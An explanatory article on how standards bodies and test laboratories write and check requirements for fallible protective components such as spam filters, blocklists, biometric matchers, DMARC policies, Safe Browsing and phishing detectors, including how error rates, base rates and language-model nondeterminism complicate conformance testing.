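# How technical standards specify requirements for components that only work probabilistically

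## Why is it hard to write a requirement for a component that is sometimes wrong?

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements for a product, service or organisation so that strangers can depend on it. A mail server in Brazil can pass a message to one in Finland because the engineers who built them followed the same standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for most of industry. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet protocols in a numbered series of documents called RFCs.

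A requirement is a statement in a standard that a product or organisation has to satisfy. Conformance means satisfying every requirement that applies, so a single failure rules it out. This is reasonable for a plug, because an inspector can measure the pin and determine whether it is within tolerance.

Spam filters, fraud detectors, face matchers and lists of dangerous websites fit this scheme badly. They are protective components, meaning parts of a system meant to detect or block something harmful. They are useful, but their builders know they will make mistakes. The standards writer therefore has to write a pass-or-fail requirement for a component that will sometimes be wrong.

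### What MUST means, and what a requirement has to be

Standards writers mark requirements with a small set of key words. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually cited as RFC 2119, defines them for the IETF. MUST, SHALL and REQUIRED mark an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD is weaker. An implementer may have valid reasons to do otherwise in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional.

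Bradner also told authors to use these imperatives sparingly, only where products could not work together without them or to limit behaviour that might do harm, and not to force one method on everybody. A requirement to block spam would seem to qualify because spam can do harm, but a requirement to block it with a particular algorithm would not.

Twenty years after RFC 2119, the IETF had to settle whether a lower-case "must" had the same defined meaning as "MUST". In RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, Leiba (2017) specified that only the capitalised words carry the defined meanings. Leiba added that plenty of text binds implementers without using any of these words, so a reader who lists the MUSTs in an RFC may still miss some of its requirements.

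ISO and IEC write "shall" where the IETF writes MUST, but the more important difference for detectors is that ISO and IEC allow only requirements that can be verified, a condition that RFC 2119 lacks. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, their drafting rules, defines a requirement as conveying objectively verifiable criteria, from which no deviation is allowed if conformance is claimed. It rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are matters of opinion.

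The 2021 edition of Part 2 appears to be the current one. ISO and IEC have since rewritten Part 1, which covers committee procedure, and ISO (2026) told its committees that the new text would take effect on 5 October 2026. Extracts from the new Part 1 in a slide deck by Japan's standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), still cite the 2021 edition of Part 2.

### Different each time, or wrong some of the time

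Engineers use "nondeterministic" for two largely unrelated properties. A component is unrepeatable if the same input can produce different outputs, and fallible if its output is wrong for some inputs. A broken calculator that always gives 5 for 2 + 2 is fallible but repeatable.

Face and fingerprint matchers can give repeatable results and still make mistakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests both kinds and requires them to be repeatable. Under NIST's *Proprietary Fingerprint Template III Test Plan and Application Programming Interface*, last updated in August 2025, the function that compares two fingerprints "shall be deterministic", meaning that the same pair must get the same similarity score every time, whatever the software compared before. Grother and Ngan (2017) set a similar rule for faces in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. NIST would check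 for matchers whose output depended on what they had processed before, and if it found one, it could stop evaluating everything from that supplier. NIST runs the tests to find out how often these repeatable scores are misleading.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can make mistakes and usually can't be relied on to give the same output twice for the same input. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible choice and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice the output often still varies.

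A language model can give different outputs for identical requests because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy service processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it, and a different batch size can change the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports an AI company's test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens.

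The size of the effect varies by model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, and in about 9% for llama3.1-8b. Both models are small by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's best models. Testers also can't always set the temperature to 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, omitted the setting for some reasoning models because they do not accept it.

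Whoever runs a language model can make its output repeatable if they accept slower speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that does this with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines had reported for its own version. A standard could therefore require repeatable output from a language model, much as NIST requires it from a matcher, but the model would then make the same mistakes every time.

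Experiments on language models support the distinction between repeatability and correctness. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to check separately whether a model repeated its answer and whether the answer was right. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The test cases could differ between runs, but the success rate stayed close to 96%. This was only three runs on one task, and accuracy is not always so stable. *M-GATE* cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs, most of all for reasoning models. A difference of that size may matter little when ranking models, but it would matter a great deal for a product with a permitted error rate of 1%.

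Unrepeatable output mainly makes a requirement harder to test, because one run is no longer enough and two laboratories can get different results from the same product. Fallibility is a more basic problem, because a component that is sometimes wrong cannot meet a requirement to always be correct, however carefully anyone tests it.

### Two kinds of error, and why "accuracy" hides them

A protective component produces a false positive when it flags a harmless case as harmful, such as a job offer that goes to the spam folder, and a false negative when it lets a harmful case through. The two errors usually harm different people to different degrees, and nobody can decide for all users at once how many false positives are worth accepting to prevent one false negative.

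A detector's missed detections and false alarms trade off against each other. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If the operator of a spam filter lowers the threshold for blocking, the filter stops more spam but also more legitimate email, such as job offers. Raising it has the opposite effect. The operating point is the threshold together with the other settings in force. An error rate is incomplete without its operating point, because the same software can produce a range of rates at different settings.

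Biometrics has its own terms for these errors, and it is easy to get them backwards. A false match means that the software has taken two different people for the same person. At a gate meant to keep impostors out, that is a false negative, because the gate has failed to detect an impostor. A false non-match turns away the rightful person, so it is a false positive. NIST reports false non-match rates at fixed false match rates. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) explains to general readers that one percentage cannot express how accurate a face recognition algorithm is, because there are two error rates.

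A single percentage is misleading when the harm is rare. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. The detector catches 900 frauds but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. The bank's staff therefore receive 10,890 alerts, of which about 8% are actual fraud.

The table compares this detector with the same detector at a stricter threshold and with no detector. At the stricter threshold, we assume the detector catches 70% of fraud and flags 0.1% of honest payments. Accuracy is the share of all payments classified correctly.

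| | Frauds caught, of 1,000 | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as described | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 98.99% |
| Same detector, stricter threshold | 700 | 999 | 41% | 99.87% |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | no alerts | 99.90% |

Treating every payment as honest is more accurate than using either detector, because nearly all payments are honest. A standard that required 99.9% accuracy would therefore fail both working detectors and pass a system that never flags fraud.

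The culprit is the base rate, the share of harmful cases among all the cases that the component sees. With *p* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful cases caught and *f* for the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alerts that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01 this gives the 8% above. If one payment in a hundred were fraudulent instead of one in a thousand, 48% of the same detector's alerts would be real at the same threshold. Whether a product meets a requirement on the share of real alerts therefore depends partly on how common fraud is among the customers, and a vendor could meet it at one bank and miss it at another. The two error rates carry over better from one bank to another, because each has only harmful or only harmless cases in its denominator. They still change if the fraudsters at the second bank use different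 methods.

All of these figures depend on knowing which payments were really fraudulent. The labels that a tester takes as correct when scoring a component are called the ground truth, but they are often less reliable than the name suggests. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains, so the bank records a theft that nobody notices as an honest payment. If the detector flags that payment, the tester wrongly counts a false positive. With spam, there may be no correct label, because one recipient may want a newsletter that another considers junk.

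### "The filter MUST block spam"

This sentence has the form of a requirement in an RFC, but it is a poor requirement. Bradner defines MUST as absolute, so a filter that misses one spam message in a billion doesn't conform. No useful filter can meet that requirement, but a useless one that blocks all mail can, because the sentence doesn't require the filter to deliver legitimate messages such as the job offer.

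Inspectors also cannot verify the requirement in the sense of the ISO/IEC Directives. The sentence does not define spam, so two inspectors may label the same message differently. It also does not specify an operating point or which messages to test on. Even if it did, a test could only refute the claim, not prove it. A filter that stops all 10,000 spam messages in a test may still let the next one through. Such a test can support the claim that the true error rate probably lies below some limit, which statisticians call a confidence bound.

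SHOULD lets an implementer deviate from a requirement for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. Replacing MUST with SHOULD therefore does not cover a filter that mistakenly misses a message its maker intended it to block. Read strictly, SHOULD would excuse a company that decided, for a good reason, not to filter at all, but it would not limit how often a filter built in good faith may fail.

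### Three other places to put the requirement

Standards writers have found ways around this problem by requiring something other than correctness from the component. NIST's two test plans are not standards, but they also use "shall" to state requirements, and they contain a small example of each approach.

An interface requirement specifies how a component receives or reports information. For example, NIST's fingerprint plan requires the comparison function to return a similarity score and a code for success or failure. An inspector can check this in minutes, but a library that returns 0.5 for every pair of fingers would also pass. An interface requirement is therefore only worth having if a later part of the system makes good use of the score.

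A process requirement specifies what an organisation must do. For example, a company that fixes a defect in its fingerprint matcher by changing one line of a configuration file must resubmit the library under a new version number. An inspector checks compliance by looking at records and conduct. The weakness is that a firm can follow every step and still have a poor product.

An outcome requirement sets a limit on measured results. Grother and Ngan had to write one for speed, and their reasoning also applies to errors. The time a matcher takes varies from one operation to the next, and they wrote that, assuming times are random, NIST "cannot regulate the maximum value". They instead set the limits at the 90th percentile, so nine comparisons in ten should take less than 5 milliseconds and the tenth may take longer. The later fingerprint plan limits the average to 10 milliseconds per comparison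 and specifies the processor and a fixed sample of data for the measurement. These details make the limit verifiable. The choice of statistic also affects what the limit permits, since an average can hide a few very slow operations and a 90th percentile ignores the slowest tenth altogether.

Under the fingerprint plan, NIST rejects a matcher that is too slow, but it only measures and publishes accuracy, so whoever buys the software has to decide how many errors are too many. A standard that set an accuracy limit would need everything the speed limit needs, plus an operating point, a ground truth and a limit for each kind of error. It would also need test cases that still resemble the real ones. That is easier with fingerprints, which change little from year to year, than with spam, which senders rewrite when it stops getting through.

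## How do email standards handle spam filters without saying how accurate they must be?

The IETF's documents on spam specify how mail servers look up evidence about a message, record it and pass it on. They set no limit on how much spam a filter may miss or how much legitimate mail it may block. The receiving server's operator decides whether to deliver a message, put it in the spam folder or refuse it. Most of the requirements therefore concern interfaces, and some concern the processes followed by the people who supply the evidence. Researchers, a certification scheme and the large mailbox providers measure accuracy separately.

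### Looking up the sender

A receiving server often begins by checking a blocklist, a published list of internet addresses that have sent spam. Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started an early and influential one in 1997. Servers query these lists through the Domain Name System (DNS), which normally translates domain names into numerical addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) documents the format. To check whether 192.0.2.99 is on the list at bad.example.com, a server reverses the four numbers and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If the lookup returns an address record, the address is listed.

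A list must have a record for every address it includes and none for any other address. It must also include 127.0.0.2 and must not include 127.0.0.1. These last two rules exist because some operators have closed a list by making it return a record for every query, which can block all incoming mail at any server still using it. A server can detect this by regularly looking up both addresses. A list can pass this test however bad its other entries are. Levine gives no policy for which addresses belong on a list or what a mail server should do about them.

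*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) sets rules for list operators, who by then ran more than 700 public lists. Operators may list addresses for any reason, even because someone insulted them, as long as they publish their criteria and keep to them. They must disclose how aggressive the list is, for instance whether one spammer gets a whole range of neighbouring addresses listed. They must normally answer removal requests within seven days and must not charge for removal.

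Lewis and Sergeant accept that every filtering technique makes occasional mistakes, and they set no limit on how many are acceptable. Several of their rules instead limit how long a mistake lasts. In their experience, some automated lists become less accurate as time passes since the last detected abuse, so they recommend that listings expire. They also make the administrator who uses a list responsible for the consequences.

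There is a good case for leaving out an error limit here, because the number of legitimate messages lost depends on how the administrator uses the list, which the list operator does not control. An aggressive list may be useful as one factor in a filter's score but harmful if a server refuses all mail from the addresses on it. The disclosure rules at least give the administrator some basis for choosing, although they don't require the operator to publish a measured error rate.

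Both blocklist documents use MUST and SHOULD, even though they are informational RFCs from the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, and not internet standards.

### Recording the results

A server can also check whether a message comes from the domain it claims. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds the domain's cryptographic signature to the message. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) defines a header, Authentication-Results, in which the server records the outcome, such as "dkim=pass", for other programs to read.

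Outside experimental use, the names of the checks and their possible results must come from a public registry, and programs must ignore results that are not in it. A server must also delete any incoming copy of the header that falsely claims to come from its own organisation, because spammers could otherwise forge a pass result. Kucherawy does not require servers to reject or filter a message that fails, and leaves the use of the results to local policy.

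The standard wording can hide differences in what servers checked. The registered check "iprev" tests whether a machine's numerical address and its domain name point to each other. People disagree about how much this check is worth, so Kucherawy did not specify exactly how to do it. Two servers can both report "iprev=pass" after doing different things, so anyone relying on the result has to find out what that server did. Even a well-defined pass has a narrow meaning. Someone who registers examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can sign mail correctly and pass DKIM.

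A server that knows which domain sent a message must still determine whether that domain is trustworthy. *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) describes how the server can query a reputation service, but does not specify how the service collects its data or calculates its ratings. The server uses its own rules to combine the answer with any other evidence it has.

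*A Media Type for Reputation Interchange* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) specifies the format of a reputation service's answer. The answer must identify the rater, the party being rated and the claim in question (such as "spam"), and give a rating from 0 to 1. The service may add its confidence in the rating, also from 0 to 1, and its sample size. For email, *A Reputation Response Set for Email Identifiers* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) makes the rating scale linear, so 0.4 is twice as strong as 0.2. A rating of 1 means that all the accumulated data support the claim.

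The worked example looks much like an error-rate specification. In it, a service reports a spam rating of 0.012 for example.com, with a confidence of 0.95 and a sample size of 16,938,213. This means the service associated example.com with spam 1.2% of the time, over almost 17 million messages, with 95% confidence in the result.

Borenstein and Kucherawy define the 95% confidence only as the provider's certainty that the value is appropriate. This must be less formal than a statistical confidence level, which belongs to a range, because the format has no field for a range. If these were independent messages with correct labels, the usual 95% interval would extend only about 0.005 percentage points either side of 1.2%, too little to show in the three decimal places that the format recommends as a maximum. Borenstein and Kucherawy also deliberately left the unit of the sample size open, because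 services collect data in different ways. One service might count messages and another complaints.

A receiver therefore cannot calculate a confidence bound from these fields alone, or safely compare two services that both report 0.95. The format would need a defined trial and a range before it could be used to check an error limit. The IETF's *Concluded WG Reputation Services (repute)* page lists this document and its three companions as Proposed Standards from November 2013, and the working group has since closed.

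### A common scale for spam scores

Once a filter has scored a message, a rule has to turn the score into an action. Users of many mail systems can write such rules in a small language called Sieve. Different filters record their scores in different ways, so a rule written for one filter could stop working when the provider switched to another. Daboo (2008), in *Sieve Email Filtering*, solved this by defining a common scale:

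| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not tested, or the system cannot tell whether anyone tested it |
| 1 | Tested and clear of spam |
| 2 to 9 | May be spam, and more likely so at higher scores |
| 10 | Definitely spam |

Daboo did not define spam or specify how to identify or handle it. Each mail system converts its filter's results to the scale in whatever way is appropriate. In Dovecot's *Pigeonhole Sieve*, one implementation, the administrator defines the conversion.

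A user can write a rule that moves every message scoring 3 or more to a spam folder, and the rule will run on any system that supports the extension. Its effect may differ between providers, because a score of 3 might mean a very suspicious message at one and a mildly suspicious message at another. Moving the rule between them could therefore change how much spam it catches and how much legitimate mail it misfiles.

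Another version of the scale runs from 0 to 100, but its scores are not necessarily probabilities. Daboo requires only that a higher percentage indicate a greater likelihood of spam, so 80% of the messages that score 80 need not be spam. A score of 0 can mean either that the message is clean or that nobody tested it, so a careful rule has to check separately whether a test took place.

### DMARC and the percentage that did not work

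DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) builds on SPF and DKIM by letting a domain's owner request a particular verdict. It protects the domain in the "From" line, which readers see and forgers can easily fake. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in that line. The owner publishes a policy for messages that fail: "none" expresses no preference, "quarantine" means the owner finds them suspicious, and "reject" means the owner considers the use of the domain invalid.

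The current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (RFC 9989; Herr and Levine, 2026), leaves the final handling of every message to the receiver, who may accept a message that fails or refuse one that passes. This discretion matters because DMARC has false positives. Forwarding a message can break SPF, and a mailing list that alters a message can break its DKIM signature, so a genuine message can look forged.

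Herr and Levine restrict the receiver in one respect. A receiver must not reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject", and without other evidence it must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". This rule comes closer to regulating the verdict than anything in the other mail documents discussed here, but it covers what evidence is enough for a rejection and does not limit how many rejections may be wrong.

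This rule is a MUST NOT in the list of conformance requirements but a SHOULD NOT in an earlier section on enforcement. Herr and Levine also admit that few receivers take precautions with forwarded mail and that their own advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing-list software has instead adapted by replacing the original address in the "From" line with one that passes.

Because strict policies can block genuine mail, domain owners wanted to introduce them gradually. The previous specification, RFC 7489 from 2015, gave them a setting called "pct", a whole number from 0 to 100. An owner moving from "quarantine" to "reject" could publish "pct=20" to ask receivers to apply the stricter policy to 20% of failing messages. If the owner had forgotten to set up authentication on a legitimate server, most of that server's mail would not be rejected while the owner found the mistake.

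In July 2021, Foster (2021) wrote on the mailing list of the working group revising DMARC that the percentage had no stable denominator. RFC 7489 defined it as a share of the domain's whole mail stream, but receivers apply a policy only to messages that fail. If a domain sends 100,000 messages and 1,000 fail, ten per cent of the stream is 10,000 messages, ten times the number of failures, while ten per cent of the failures is 100. Todd Herr replied that the latest draft already defined the percentage as a share of failing messages and now warned owners not to count on receivers applying the number they asked for.

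That repaired the definition, but the domain owner still had no good way to choose the number. The failing messages at a receiver include both genuine mail and forgeries, and the forgers decide how many forgeries to send. Foster considered a case in which 80% of failing messages are genuine and the receiver blocks a random 20% of them:

| | Accepted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 64% | 16% |
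| Forged | 16% | 4% |

The receiver handles 68% of the messages correctly, but it would handle 80% correctly if it accepted all of them. Random selection can't get more messages right than the better of accepting everything or rejecting everything, whatever share of the messages is genuine, because it ignores whether each message is genuine. Foster did not want to tell an executive that a message was lost because "the random number generator told me to do it".

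This objection is strong from the receiver's point of view, but it doesn't fully account for the purpose of "pct", which was meant to limit the damage while an owner found errors in its own configuration. Random selection can do that even though it is a poor way to sort mail. Foster acknowledged that owners need feedback and proposed an intermediate policy based on weaker checks instead of chance, but RFC 9989 contains no such policy.

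In Appendix A.6 of the new specification, Herr and Levine explain why they removed "pct". Receivers usually did not apply it accurately unless the value was 0 or 100, and the errors at other values varied widely between implementations. A value of 100 was easy because it required no selection.

The value 0 had meanwhile acquired an unplanned use. Taken literally, it meant that receivers should apply the stricter policy to no messages. Some mailing lists and mailbox providers instead took it as a signal to rewrite the "From" line so that the message would not fail DMARC further on. By comparing reports from before and after they published "pct=0", domain owners could work out how much of their mail passed through intermediaries that did not rewrite the line, and so how much they might lose under a stricter policy.

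Herr and Levine kept this function but dropped the number. A new setting, "t" (for testing), has only the values "y" and "n", which correspond to the old 0 and 100. With "t=y", the owner asks receivers not to apply the published policy but still to carry out any special handling, such as rewriting. The owner can expect receivers to apply the next milder policy to failing messages, so "reject" becomes "quarantine" and "quarantine" becomes "none".

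The history of "pct" is good evidence against asking thousands of independent operators to treat a set percentage of cases differently, at least without an agreed denominator or a test of whether they do it. At small receivers, chance alone could easily make a correct implementation look broken. If ten messages fail and a server selects each with a probability of 20%, it will select exactly two only about 30% of the time.

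The case is much weaker evidence against limits on error rates. "Pct" was an instruction about what share of failing messages to treat strictly, not a measure of how often anyone was wrong. The appendix also does not quantify the inaccuracies or explain what caused them. A laboratory that runs one filter on a fixed set of labelled messages knows the total and can count the errors, which a domain owner asking strangers to apply "pct=20" could not do.

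### Where people measure accuracy

NIST did run such tests from 2005 to 2007, in the spam track of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research competitions. The test software gave each filter messages in the order they had originally arrived. The filter classified each message as spam or not and gave it a score. In the basic task, it then received the correct label, as if a user were correcting every mistake. The main public collection in 2005 had 92,189 messages, about 57% of them spam.

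The organisers reported the share of legitimate mail misclassified and the share of spam misclassified separately. They also used a measure that does not depend on the threshold: the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a lower spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This was about 0.02% for the best filter on the 2005 public collection. Because the filters and the spam are both old, that result is weak evidence of how current products perform.

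Real users do not label every message immediately, so later rounds of the track included tasks in which the labels arrived late or only for some of the mail. Filters generally did worse with delayed feedback. A laboratory measuring a filter that learns from its users therefore has to specify how much correction the filter gets, as well as which messages it sees.

TREC ranked filters but had no pass mark. Virus Bulletin, a British testing organisation, does set one in its VBSpam certification. In the formula it has used in recent years, the final score is

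spam catch rate − 5 × weighted false positive rate,

with both rates in per cent, and a product needs at least 98 to pass. The false positive rate is weighted because a blocked newsletter counts for less than a blocked personal or business message. Virus Bulletin also requires reasonably prompt delivery, so a filter can't gain an advantage by holding messages back until it knows more about them.

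The factor of 5 reflects a judgment that blocking 1% of the legitimate mail is as bad as missing 5% of the spam. A filter that blocks no legitimate mail can pass while missing up to 2% of the spam, but one that catches all the spam can block at most 0.4% of the legitimate mail. A filter that blocks everything would satisfy "the filter MUST block spam", but it scores 100 − 500 = −400.

Because the formula uses rates, the penalty for a single mistake depends on how many legitimate and spam messages the test contains. With 2,000 legitimate messages and 100,000 spam messages, ignoring newsletters, blocking one legitimate message lowers the score by 0.25 points, as much as missing 250 spam messages. If the test had 10,000 legitimate messages instead, one false positive would lower the score only as much as 50 missed spam messages. Testers of anti-phishing and anti-malware products also have to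 decide how to weigh false alarms against missed threats.

Mailbox providers have set a numerical limit on senders' complaint rates rather than on filter accuracy. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%, and it advises staying below 0.1%. Yahoo introduced a 0.3% limit at the same time. If all 5,000 messages reach inboxes, 15 complaints are enough to hit the limit.

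This is an outcome requirement, and it avoids the argument over what counts as spam by counting a message as spam when the recipient clicks to report it. If enough people report a newsletter, the sender fails the requirement even if all of them signed up for it. Google does the counting, so senders do not have to agree on a method as receivers did with "pct".

The complaint rate still depends partly on Google's own filter. Google divides complaints by messages delivered to active users' inboxes. Mail that the filter sends straight to the spam folder does not count, and few people see it there to complain. A sender whose worst messages all go to spam can therefore have a low complaint rate.

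## How are lists of dangerous sites and malware detectors specified and tested?

Web browsers block dangerous pages by checking addresses against a list, much as mail servers use blocklists. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use Google's list, Safe Browsing. Google specifies the lookup precisely enough that two programmers working separately should get the same answer for the same address and list. Nobody has specified as precisely what makes a page dangerous enough to list. Web standards also do not limit how often the list may be wrong, so most numerical limits come from organisations that test security products.

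### A Safe Browsing check, step by step

Suppose someone clicks on a link to login.example.com/account/reset.html. Google's *Local List Mode* sets out the simpler version of the current protocol, version 5. The browser does the following:

1. It makes a set of shorter addresses by dropping parts from the front of the domain name and the end of the path. This link yields six, from the full address down to example.com/, so Google can list a single page, a folder or a whole domain.
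2. It puts each address through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit number called a hash, and takes the first 32 bits.
3. It looks for these shortened hashes in a list stored on the device. If none is there, it treats the page as safe without contacting Google.
4. If one is there, the browser sends it to Google's server, which returns the full hashes of all the listed addresses that begin with those 32 bits.
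5. If a full hash matches too, the result is UNSAFE and the browser can show a warning. Otherwise the result is SAFE.

The browser also stores the server's replies until they expire, and checks them before asking again.

The shortened hashes save space and keep most browsing private, but they produce accidental matches. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values. If the list had a million entries, a harmless address would match one by chance about once in 4,300 times, and a harmless link that yields six addresses would produce a match about once in 700. Checking the full hash removes practically all of these matches, so a false match at step 3 causes a short delay rather than a false warning.

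The protocol also specifies that if the browser can't reach the server at step 4, the result is SAFE. A network fault can therefore let a dangerous page through, but the alternative would be to warn people about harmless pages whenever Google's server was down.

A list stored on a device is always slightly out of date. Google's *Overview* explains that local lists have become less effective as threats have grown in number and speed. In Google's *Real Time Mode*, the browser therefore stores a list of sites that are probably harmless and checks any other address with the server. It uses the local procedure above for addresses on the list and whenever the server can't be reached.

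### What Google requires of the warning

These steps don't cover how a page gets onto the list. Google's *Web Risk advisory* says that its lists come from automatic algorithms and user feedback, and that they may include safe sites by mistake. The protocol returns only a verdict and the type of threat, with no score or confidence level, so a browser cannot tell a borderline case from an obvious one.

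Google instead regulates how developers describe the verdict. Under its *Permitted Use* rules, a warning must not lead users to believe that a page is unsafe "without a doubt", and must use a qualifying word such as "suspected" or "likely". The product's documentation must state that both false positives and false negatives occur. This wording is easy to check, but it doesn't tell users how common errors are, since the same "suspected" appears however strong Google's evidence is.

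Google's *Terms of Service* forbid developers to warn about a listed page, or block it, unless the application has received updated information from Google within the past thirty minutes. Like expiry dates on email blocklists, this rule limits how long errors last, but not how many there are. Once Google corrects a mistake, a browser that follows the rule should stop repeating it within about half an hour.

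### What web standards require

The two central specifications for browsers are the HTML Standard and the Fetch Standard, which covers how browsers request pages and files. The Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), run by the main browser makers, publishes both. Neither standard requires a browser to check addresses against a list of dangerous sites, or limits the errors in such a list if the browser uses one. Fetch does require browsers to block some requests, such as those to network ports reserved for other services (port 25, for instance, carries email) and those that a site's published security policy forbids, but a browser can decide these cases with certainty from the request and the policy.

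The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's other main standards body, came closer in 2010 with *Web Security Context: User Interface Guidelines*. The guidelines require a browser's danger messages to interrupt what the user is doing and keep the user away from the site until they respond. W3C intended these messages for dangers that the browser has positively identified, not for mere risks. Few entries on an automatically compiled list could meet that condition if read literally, and Google's rules forbid developers from claiming that they do.

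Until this month, one set of industry rules mentioned Safe Browsing by name. A website needs a certificate from a company called a certification authority to prove to browsers that it controls its domain name. These authorities and the browser makers agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, and those rules had a provision on "High Risk Certificate Requests". Under version 2.2.8 of the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, from June 2026, an authority "SHALL develop, maintain, and implement documented procedures" that identify such requests and require "additional verification activity" before approval, "as reasonably necessary".

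The provision required procedures but specified very little about their content. Each authority could flag requests by its own criteria, which "may include" names on the Google Safe Browsing list, so an authority could conform without ever checking that list. An authority could also conform if it issued a certificate to a listed site after some extra checks, because the provision required verification, not refusal. An auditor could confirm that the procedures existed, but had no figure to compare their results with.

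The CA/Browser Forum has now dropped the provision. It posted the voting results for the ballot "Remove High Risk language from TLS BR and EVG" on 28 October 2026 and lists the resulting release under 2 December. A ballot on certificates for signing software suggests one possible motive. Morton (2023), in *Ballot CSC-??: High Risk Requirements Update*, proposed deleting the term from those rules because they required no action on a high-risk application. The rules for website certificates did require action, but left the choice of action almost entirely to the certificate authority.

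After issuing a certificate, authorities must investigate any complaint of fraud or misuse and send a preliminary report within 24 hours. If they obtain evidence that a certificate was misused, they should revoke it within 24 hours and must do so within five days, unless it was issued for a week or less. These deadlines are easy to audit, but many phishing pages (pages that impersonate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or card numbers) will have disappeared before the deadlines pass.

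### Rules for the testers

Someone choosing a security product therefore has to rely on tests. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, writes rules for these tests. Its members include testing laboratories and the companies whose products they test. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers how testers and vendors should behave. An earlier draft, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2017), describes its content as the information they must give each other and how they should give it. The standard sets no pass mark for products, so a test can comply with it even if every product does badly.

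AMTSO's compliance record for one test, *Artifact Security Scam and Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), states, for example, that the laboratory notified vendors on 12 December 2025, through a public test plan and a contact list, and published the test on 6 May 2026. It names six vendors, including Bitdefender, McAfee and Trend Micro. Anyone can use the record to check that the vendors had notice, but not to judge how well their products worked.

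AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) advise testers to confirm that each page is working when they test it, and not to count a failure to block a dead page as a miss. Testers should also check for false alarms by visiting the websites of legitimate shops and banks. Many products give graded or ambiguous warnings, so testers have to decide in advance which warnings count as detection, and apply the same rule to every product. AMTSO lets testers decide how much weight to give each type of error.

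Testers can take phishing pages from a shared collection, but vendors may have the same collection. A product could then score well by copying the list, and do worse on pages that nobody has reported yet. Testers can instead build imitation phishing pages, but many products rate a page partly by its reputation, and a new imitation has none. A product may therefore rate the imitation as more suspicious than a real attack on a hijacked website with a long, clean history, or less suspicious than one on a server that criminals have used before.

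Vendors may challenge individual results before publication. If the tester agrees that a case was unsuitable, the guidelines call for removing it from every product's results, which keeps the comparison fair. These removals may still raise every product's score, because vendors have more reason to challenge cases their products missed than cases they got right. The resulting percentages can therefore be reliable for ranking products but overstate how well the products protect users. A standard that set a minimum detection rate would need an accurate estimate of protection.

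### Tests with a pass mark

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, certifies products for phishing protection. Its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* calls for at least 100 phishing sites, collected from spam emails and with a web crawler, and at least 100 legitimate online banking sites. Products run at their default settings with full access to their makers' online services, which is the operating point most customers will use. To be certified in recent rounds, a product has needed to block at least 85% of the phishing sites without blocking any of the legitimate ones.

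"No false alarms" applies only to the sites in the test. A product that wrongly blocks 1% of all banking sites would have a 37% chance of wrongly blocking none in a sample of 100. The detection result is also uncertain at this sample size. A product that really blocks 80% of phishing sites would reach the pass mark of 85 out of 100 about 13% of the time, and one that blocks 90% would miss it about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the sites are independent, but criminals often copy one phishing kit to many addresses, which makes the result even less certain.

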